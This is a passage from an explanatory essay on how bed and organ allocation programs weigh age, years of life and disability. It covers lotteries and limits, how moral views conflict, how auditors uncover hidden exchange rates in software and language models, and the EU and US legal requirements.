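Asking about outcomes also did not let participants decide how age should count. "Years gained per heart" already counts a year the same at every age and in every state of health. Participants could give that measure more or less weight, but they could not change how it treats age or ask for a smaller gap between age groups. Freedman's participants, by contrast, could see each patient's age but not how a rule would affect the whole system. A health service could sensibly ask both kinds of question, but it should still leave the decision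 to a public body, because survey participants aren't accountable to the patients who lose out.

### Limits and lotteries

If the objective uses weights, a large enough gain in one place can outweigh any loss in another. A hard limit rules out some results no matter how large the gain. For example, Freedman's program never gives up a transplant to favour a patient with a higher score.

Suppose 100 younger and 100 older patients each need a bed, but there are only 100 beds, and everyone without one dies. With a bed, each younger patient would live 30 more years and each older patient 10.

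| Rule | Beds for younger patients | Beds for older patients | Years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most years | 100 | 0 | 3,000 |
| At least a 10% chance for everyone | 90 | 10 | 2,800 |
| Chances at most 20 points apart | 60 | 40 | 2,200 |
| Equal lottery | 50 | 50 | 2,000 |

Every rule saves 100 lives, but each bed that goes to an older patient instead of a younger one saves 20 fewer years of life. Adjusting the weights could not reliably produce the compromises in the middle rows. The younger group would still get every bed if the program multiplied older patients' years by less than 3, and the older group would get every bed if it multiplied them by more than 3. A designer who wants both groups to have some chance of getting a bed needs to use a limit or a lottery.

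However, limiting the gap between groups can leave usable beds empty. If only 20 of the older patients could benefit from a bed, a program that kept the groups within 20 points of each other could treat only 40 younger patients, leaving 40 beds empty. The specification should forbid leaving a usable bed empty to meet a limit.

The objective should also specify whether the limit applies to the gap in access or the gap in survival. Suppose there are 100 beds for two equally large groups of patients, one younger and one older. With a bed, 90% of the younger patients and 60% of the older ones survive, and without one, nobody does. If access is equal, each group gets 50 beds and 75 patients survive. Equal chances of survival would require 40 beds for the younger group and 60 for the older, and 72 patients would survive.

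A lottery can also stop a small majority from deciding every case. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), a follow-up to Freedman's study, points out that a program with fixed scores always saves the higher-scoring type of patient. By those scores, about 60% of people would choose a healthy 30-year-old who drinks heavily over a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks, so the program would choose the 30-year-old in every tie between them. A draw with odds of 60 to 40 would reflect the disagreement better, but patients may reasonably object to odds that come from an opinion poll. An equal draw is easier to justify when the arguments are close.

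The hospital group's specification gives the four 80-year-olds no chance of being saved. Reserving a 10% chance for them and splitting the rest equally would lower the expected gain from 52 years to 49.2 but raise the expected number of survivors from 1.5 to 1.75.

### Can a program ignore age?

Some designers would prefer to ban age from the objective altogether. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which Germany's transport minister appointed, did this for self-driving cars. According to Engineering News' *What’s right and what’s wrong in a world where machines drive us*, the commission ruled out any distinction by age, sex, or physical or mental ability in an unavoidable accident. But it accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries could be justifiable. In TUM's *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interviewer asked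 commission member Christoph Lütge whether a car should hit a child or an older person. He replied that cars should not decide by personal characteristics.

Under the ban, the program still compares lives, but it values a young life and an old life equally. Because it can't use age, or anything that reveals it, it has to use the same number of remaining years, *L*, for every survivor. Saving *n* people then scores *n* × *L*, so the option that saves the most people always wins. In the three-rescue case, the program would save the four 80-year-olds.

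Counting lives may well be right for a car, which has no access to anyone's medical history. In a hospital, a ban on using age is harder to enforce, because doctors need forecasts to know whom a treatment would help. Frailty, kidney function and past illnesses tend to change with age, so a program that uses them can recover much of the information that age would have provided. The American lung score gives explicit points for age only to patients under 18. Yet two directors of a lung transplant programme in Tampa told HRSA that the score's emphasis on long-term survival already puts older patients with scarred lungs at a disadvantage.

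The effect depends heavily on how far ahead the program forecasts survival. With the Gompertz death rates used earlier for vaccines, 99% of 50-year-olds and 85% of 80-year-olds survive one year, but 88% and 8% survive ten. A program with accurate forecasts and no access to age would favour the 50-year-old slightly if it used one-year survival and by 11 to 1 if it used ten-year survival. A ban on using age therefore has to state which forecasts the program may use and how far ahead they may extend.

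### When moral views disagree

People can accept every forecast and still disagree about whether to count lives, years or a fair innings. Lives and years have no common unit, so a designer who gives each view a weight and adds up the scores has to decide how much a year counts relative to a life, which is part of what people disagree about.

A more cautious program compares the options under each view. It chooses an option if that option is better under at least one view and no other option is better under any view. It draws lots if the options tie under every view, and otherwise sends the case to people. The next table applies this rule to three invented choices, again assuming that anyone without a bed dies.

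| Who could get the bed | Most lives | Most years | Fair innings of 70 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 40-year-old gaining 40 years, or a 75-year-old gaining 10 | No preference | The 40-year-old | The 40-year-old | The 40-year-old gets the bed |
| Two 75-year-olds in turn, gaining 10 years each, or one 35-year-old with a longer stay, gaining 45 | The two 75-year-olds | The 35-year-old | The 35-year-old | People decide |
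| A 65-year-old with an 80% chance of surviving and then living 18 years, or a 45-year-old with a 20% chance and 37 years | The 65-year-old | The 65-year-old (14.4 expected years against 7.4) | No preference | The 65-year-old gets the bed |

How often the views agree depends on the treatment. A program that considered only lives and years could have set the order of COVID-19 vaccinations in the United States by itself, but the views would conflict much more often over donor organs.

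Choosing which views to list is also a moral choice. Adding the view that the younger patient always comes first would send the last case in the table to people, and a hospital that listed only one view would never find a disagreement. Whoever approves the specification should therefore approve the list too.

The program should find conflicts by calculation, because language models have been poor at recognising which cases people find hard. Dickerson and colleagues also warn that when a model keeps returning the same answer, that answer can seem authoritative and harder to contest. The program should show staff how the views divide instead of giving them a single recommendation. A named panel of doctors and outsiders, including older and disabled people, could make the decisions, record their reasons and hear appeals.

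Doctors will object that this takes too long. A panel that meets tomorrow can't help a patient who will die tonight, and a donor heart lasts at most about four hours outside the body. Freedman and colleagues mention decisions that nobody could make case by case, such as a car's split-second choice.

Most of the deliberation can happen beforehand. The hospital group can run the program on past admissions and invented cases, ask the panel to rule on each kind of conflict, and add the rulings to the specification. The program then applies them immediately in an emergency. If a conflict arises that nobody foresaw, two panel members on call could have ten minutes to decide while staff keep treating everyone as well as they can. If they don't decide in time, the program follows the specification's defaults, which include drawing lots when scores are close. In a disaster, most unforeseen conflicts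 might be settled this way, so the panel should approve the defaults too.

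## How can a finished system be checked for hidden weights?

The hospital group wrote down its weights before anyone built the program. Many hospitals will instead buy a finished program whose maker says only that it "saves the most lives". An outsider can work out whose lives it favours by entering invented patients and recording the program's choices, often without seeing the code.

### Start with what the program counts

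An auditor should check the target variable (what the system predicts) and the time horizon before the list of inputs. A program can use the same inputs to predict either survival to day 90 or remaining years of life, but only the second target counts the decades a young patient may live after day 90.

Experts can miss hidden weights in systems they built. Narayanan and colleagues note that a 2024 paper by the developers of the British liver score discussed the five-year limit but did not mention that it pushed younger patients down the ranking. The patient group that objected in 2015 had predicted this effect from the limit alone. An auditor should write down the same kind of prediction before testing the system, so that the results can contradict it.

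### Change one thing at a time

Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old who needed a liver, asked the health service how the score worked and was repeatedly told she wouldn't understand. She then found a web app, built by a surgeon and his team, that calculates the score. Trying it let her see, without knowing the formula, how the score treated younger patients.

An auditor can do this systematically with pairs of patients who differ in one respect. Everyone in the table would die without treatment.

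| Patient 1 | Patient 2 | What a preference would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 55, 10 years left if treated | Aged 75, 10 years left if treated | A weight on age itself |
| Aged 65, uses a wheelchair, 10 years left | Aged 65, no disability, 10 years left | A weight on disability itself |
| Aged 65, 30 years left | Aged 65, 10 years left | A weight on years gained |

Age and years left need separate tests because younger people usually have more years left. One program could count years, while another ignores survival time but gives everyone under 65 three times the weight. Both would give a 55-year-old with 30 years left the same weight as three 75-year-olds with ten years each. If the 55-year-old had a cancer that left only ten years, the first program would give that patient the same weight as one 75-year-old, while the second would still give the weight of three. Someone who objects to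 the second program could ask its maker to delete the age weight. The first program has no such weight and favors younger patients only when they have more years left.

Many programs calculate a patient's remaining years from their age, so the auditor can't set the two independently. The auditor can instead give the younger test patient an illness that lowers their forecast to match the older patient's. To check how the program treats disability, the auditor also needs a test that lets the forecast change, because a program with no direct penalty for disability can still rank disabled patients lower if it predicts they will die sooner.

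### Find the exchange rate

The auditor can then measure how strong a preference is. Parra-Mujica and colleagues asked the public to choose between saving one 55-year-old with 30 years left and a growing number of 75-year-olds with ten years each, and the auditor can give a program the same choice. A program with fixed scores will switch to the older group at some number, which the auditor can narrow down by using larger groups. For example, a choice between two 55-year-olds and five 75-year-olds tests a rate of 2.5 older people to one younger person.

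If the answers vary from one run to the next, the auditor needs a choice curve. Suppose a program answers each version of the question 100 times, with these invented results:

| Number of 75-year-olds | Times it chose the 55-year-old |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90 |
| 2 | 54 |
| 3 | 26 |
| 4 | 12 |
| 5 | 7 |

A standard curve for such data is

$$P(\text{55-year-old chosen})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b\ln n)}}$$

where *n* is the number of 75-year-olds. The best fit is about *a* = 2.23 and *b* = 3.00. The program is indifferent when the chance is one half, which happens when *a* = *b* ln *n*, so *n* = *e*^(2.23/3.00), or about 2.1. With this many answers, the margin of error runs from roughly 1.9 to 2.3. The program therefore doesn't count lives equally, which would give 1, or count years equally, which would give 3.

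As with the public's answers, different rules can produce the same number. If the earlier pairs showed no weight on age itself, at least three rules would still fit. To tell these rules apart, a tester can ask a second question in which the 55-year-old has 25 years left and each 75-year-old has five.

| Possible rule | Rate at 30 years against 10 | Rate at 25 years against 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Years count, but only up to 21 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
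| Years count, discounted at 4% | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Years count, plus a bonus of 8.2 years per life saved | 2.1 | 2.5 |

A rate of exactly 1 is also ambiguous. The designers may believe that every life counts the same, or they may have counted only the next five years of life, which all these patients would survive.

### Change the settings and count the differences

An auditor who has the scoring formula can rerun old decisions under different settings. The program in the next table maximises years gained, using a national life table and a health weight of 1. Each cell shows the scores of the two options, again assuming that anyone without a bed dies.

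| Choice | Original settings | Five-year horizon | Local life tables | Weight of 0.6 for paralysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One aged 30, or two aged 70 in turn | 50 or 28 | 5 or 10 (reversed) | 50 or 28 | 50 or 28 |
| One aged 50 who is paralysed, or one aged 60 | 27 or 22 | 5 or 5 (tie) | 27 or 22 | 16.2 or 22 (reversed) |
| One aged 45 from a poor district, or one aged 50 from a rich one | 37 or 33 | 5 or 5 (tie) | 31 or 35 (reversed) | 37 or 33 |
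| One aged 40, or one aged 80 | 42 or 8 | 5 or 5 (tie) | 42 or 8 | 42 or 8 |

The shorter horizon changes all four decisions, and the other two settings change one each. Ties count as changes because something still has to break them, and if the software picks whoever is higher on its list, the order of the list decides who lives.

The auditor should also record who loses from each change. The health weight reverses one decision in four, and every reversal will go against a disabled patient.

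### Check what happened to real patients

Testing a program on invented patients can't show whether its forecasts are right. Narayanan and colleagues describe a model that predicted a lower risk of complications for pneumonia patients who had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, but it existed because hospitals sent those patients to intensive care, where they got better treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed intensive care, it would have denied these patients the treatment that lowered their risk.

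An auditor should compare forecasts with results for each age group and for disabled and non-disabled patients. Suppose a program gives beds to the patients it predicts are most likely to survive. Of 100 disabled patients with a forecast of 60%, 72 survive, while of 100 non-disabled patients with the same forecast, 60 do. The same rule applies to everyone, but disabled patients need a better actual chance of survival to get the same score. The program may have learned this from records of cases in which doctors stopped treating disabled patients earlier.

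This check covers only patients who got a bed. Nobody can observe how long the others would have lived with one, so if a group was denied beds because of a wrong forecast, that forecast may never be tested.

### Extra checks for language models

A language model usually has no stated target variable for such choices, and its answers can depend on details that shouldn't matter. Auditors can adapt several checks from recent experiments.

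Repeating each question helps because one answer may be a fluke. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) explains that variation between runs of one model is sampling noise, not disagreement between people. If a model gives the same answer in 54 of 100 runs, that does not mean 54% of some population agrees.

An auditor should present each pair of patients in both orders and report the results for each order separately. If the results were combined, a model that always picked the first patient listed would choose each patient half the time and appear indifferent between them. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that reversing a list of answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted models' survey answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

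An auditor can **reword the question** and see whether the system's decision changes. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026), three models changed their decision 3% of the time when nothing had changed, at most 9% of the time when the question was reworded, and 23% of the time when its ethical content was reversed. Without the 3% baseline, an auditor could mistake ordinary noise for an effect of the wording.

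A test for hidden weights should let the system say it has no preference. *Randomness, Not Representation* retested the exchange rates between lives of different nationalities reported in *Utility Engineering* (2025). When GPT-4o could answer "no preference", it gave that answer for every pair of countries. When it had to choose, its answers produced a ranking of countries.

The effect of offering a coin toss depends on the dilemma. The models that Dickerson and colleagues tested rarely tossed a coin between kidney patients. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) describes cases in which one patient's drinking, smoking, drug use or diet might have caused the illness. In those cases, models mostly chose to allocate the kidney at random, while most people chose the patient who was less to blame. An auditor therefore has to offer the random option in the kind of case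 the model will face, and report how often the model chooses it alongside the exchange rate from its other answers.

**A model's answers should fit together.** *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) sets out conditions that choices must meet to count as preferences. For example, a model that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Exchange rates allow a similar test. If a model values one 55-year-old as much as 2.1 people aged 75, and one 75-year-old as much as 1.5 people aged 85, it should value one 55-year-old as much as about 3.2 people aged 85. If it answers 8 when asked to compare those two ages directly, it has no single exchange rate between them.

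### Is it a bad forecast or a hidden weight?

A model that sends too few people to hospital may be underestimating their danger, or it may be putting too much weight on avoiding wasted visits. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, separate the two by asking for the chance of an emergency in one conversation and for a recommendation in another. They then find the chance at which the model starts recommending emergency care. For someone who minimises expected cost, that threshold is

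$$\text{threshold}=\frac{\text{cost of an unnecessary visit}}{\text{cost of an unnecessary visit}+\text{cost of a missed emergency}}$$

If missing an emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%.

An earlier study had found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, caught only 48% of emergencies. Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind it, and found that it ranked patients well by urgency. When they told the model that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary visit, it caught about 50% more emergencies than the service had, without making more unnecessary referrals. The referral threshold did not explain the whole gap, and they could not test the original service because it is no longer available.

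Without instructions, the weights varied between models, and even between settings of the same model. Stating a weight usually moved decisions in the right direction, but not always by the right amount. Claude models' decisions changed less than the instructions implied, and those of some small models without reasoning barely changed. A hospital that writes its weights into a prompt still has to test whether the model follows them.

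The same method could uncover an age weight. If a model sends 30-year-olds to hospital once their chance of an emergency reaches 1 in 11, but 80-year-olds only once it reaches 1 in 4, a missed emergency counts as much as ten unnecessary visits at 30 and three at 80. If an unnecessary visit is equally bad at both ages, one missed emergency at 30 counts as much as about 3.3 at 80.

### From consistency scores to value labels

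An early attempt to measure whether models follow a doctor's priorities came from Kohane (2024), in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*. Three models decided which patient in each of 200 pairs a doctor should see first. They then saw 100 of Kohane's own decisions on other pairs and tried again. His Alignment Compliance Index scores the change:

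$$\text{ACI}=(C_{\text{after}}-C_{\text{before}})+\lambda\,(P_{\text{after}}-P_{\text{before}})$$

*C* is the model's agreement with the doctor, and *P* is its agreement with itself across three runs. For both, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kohane set λ, the weight on consistency, to 1.

The examples helped GPT-4o, which scored 0.42 on the index, but made Claude 3.5 Sonnet (−0.37) and Gemini Advanced (−0.34) worse. When Kohane instead told the models to maximise QALYs, GPT-4o got the highest score in the study, 1.07, even though its agreement with him fell from 0.17 to 0.09, because its self-agreement rose from −0.14 to 1.00. A model can therefore raise its score by becoming consistently wrong, so an auditor should report agreement with the human and self-agreement separately.

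Kohane also worked on the 2026 study by Chandak and colleagues, which replaced the single doctor with a panel of 25. It presents 50 dilemmas that set four values against each other: respecting the patient's wishes, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. In 24 of them, no more than 70% of the doctors chose the same option, yet models usually gave the same answer almost every time. Most models' priorities fell within the range of the individual doctors. Four were outliers, giving the patient's wishes 6% to 13% of the weight, compared with 44% for the whole panel.

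Those percentages depend on who labels each option with the values it serves. When other doctors relabelled the options, the top value stayed the same for only six of the 12 models. An exchange rate between ages is easier to interpret because a patient's age doesn't depend on anyone's judgment.

Kohane has also led a proposal to put such results on a label. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* describes the label as a way to show, for example, whether a tool puts saving money ahead of the patient's wishes. It would combine what the developer says about the design with results from standard test cases. Those cases would need to be replaced regularly, since a model may have seen published ones in training. What counts as a good result may also vary by place. Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* describes a related project of Kohane's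 that compares models with decisions made in rural India and in Chinese and American cities.

For a program that allocates beds or organs, a useful label would give the time horizon, the exchange rate between ages and the effect of a disability when nothing else differs. It could show that a hospital that promised to count every life equally is using a rate of 2.1, but not that this rate is wrong. Harris would call it unfair to the old, while someone who counts years would call it unfair to the young. More testing would make the estimate more precise but would not reduce their disagreement.

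### What the law requires

The law settles a few of these questions and requires some testing. The AI Act (European Union, 2024) classifies systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk, along with systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health care. It is less clear whether the high-risk category includes a program that ranks people already on a transplant list.

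Developers of high-risk systems will have to assess and reduce risks to health and fundamental rights, and make sure that people can oversee the system. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), having a person approve each decision doesn't exempt a developer from these duties. The draft also treats several linked programs as one system if together they influence the decision, so a developer couldn't avoid the duties by splitting a triage tool into parts that look harmless.

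None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, instead of 2 August 2026, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Medical devices fall in the later group, and Mondaq's *EU AI Act omnibus provisional deal announced* predicts that they will also remain under medical device law. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments also extend the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. This helps auditors, who cannot compare results for disabled patients without knowing who is disabled.

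In the United States, the Affordable Care Act bars health programmes that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. A 2024 rule from the federal health department applied this ban to any tool that supports decisions about patients, from an AI program to a paper flowchart. As adopted, the rule requires hospitals, from May 2025, to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use one of these traits as an input and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them.

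The search starts with the inputs when it should start with the results. It could miss a program that leaves out age but heavily favours the young by forecasting survival 20 years ahead, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply. An exchange rate above 1 between younger and older patients isn't automatically illegal, since federal law allows some distinctions by age. A health weight that leads to a disabled patient being denied a bed is much harder to defend, because of the separate Section 504 rule on disability.
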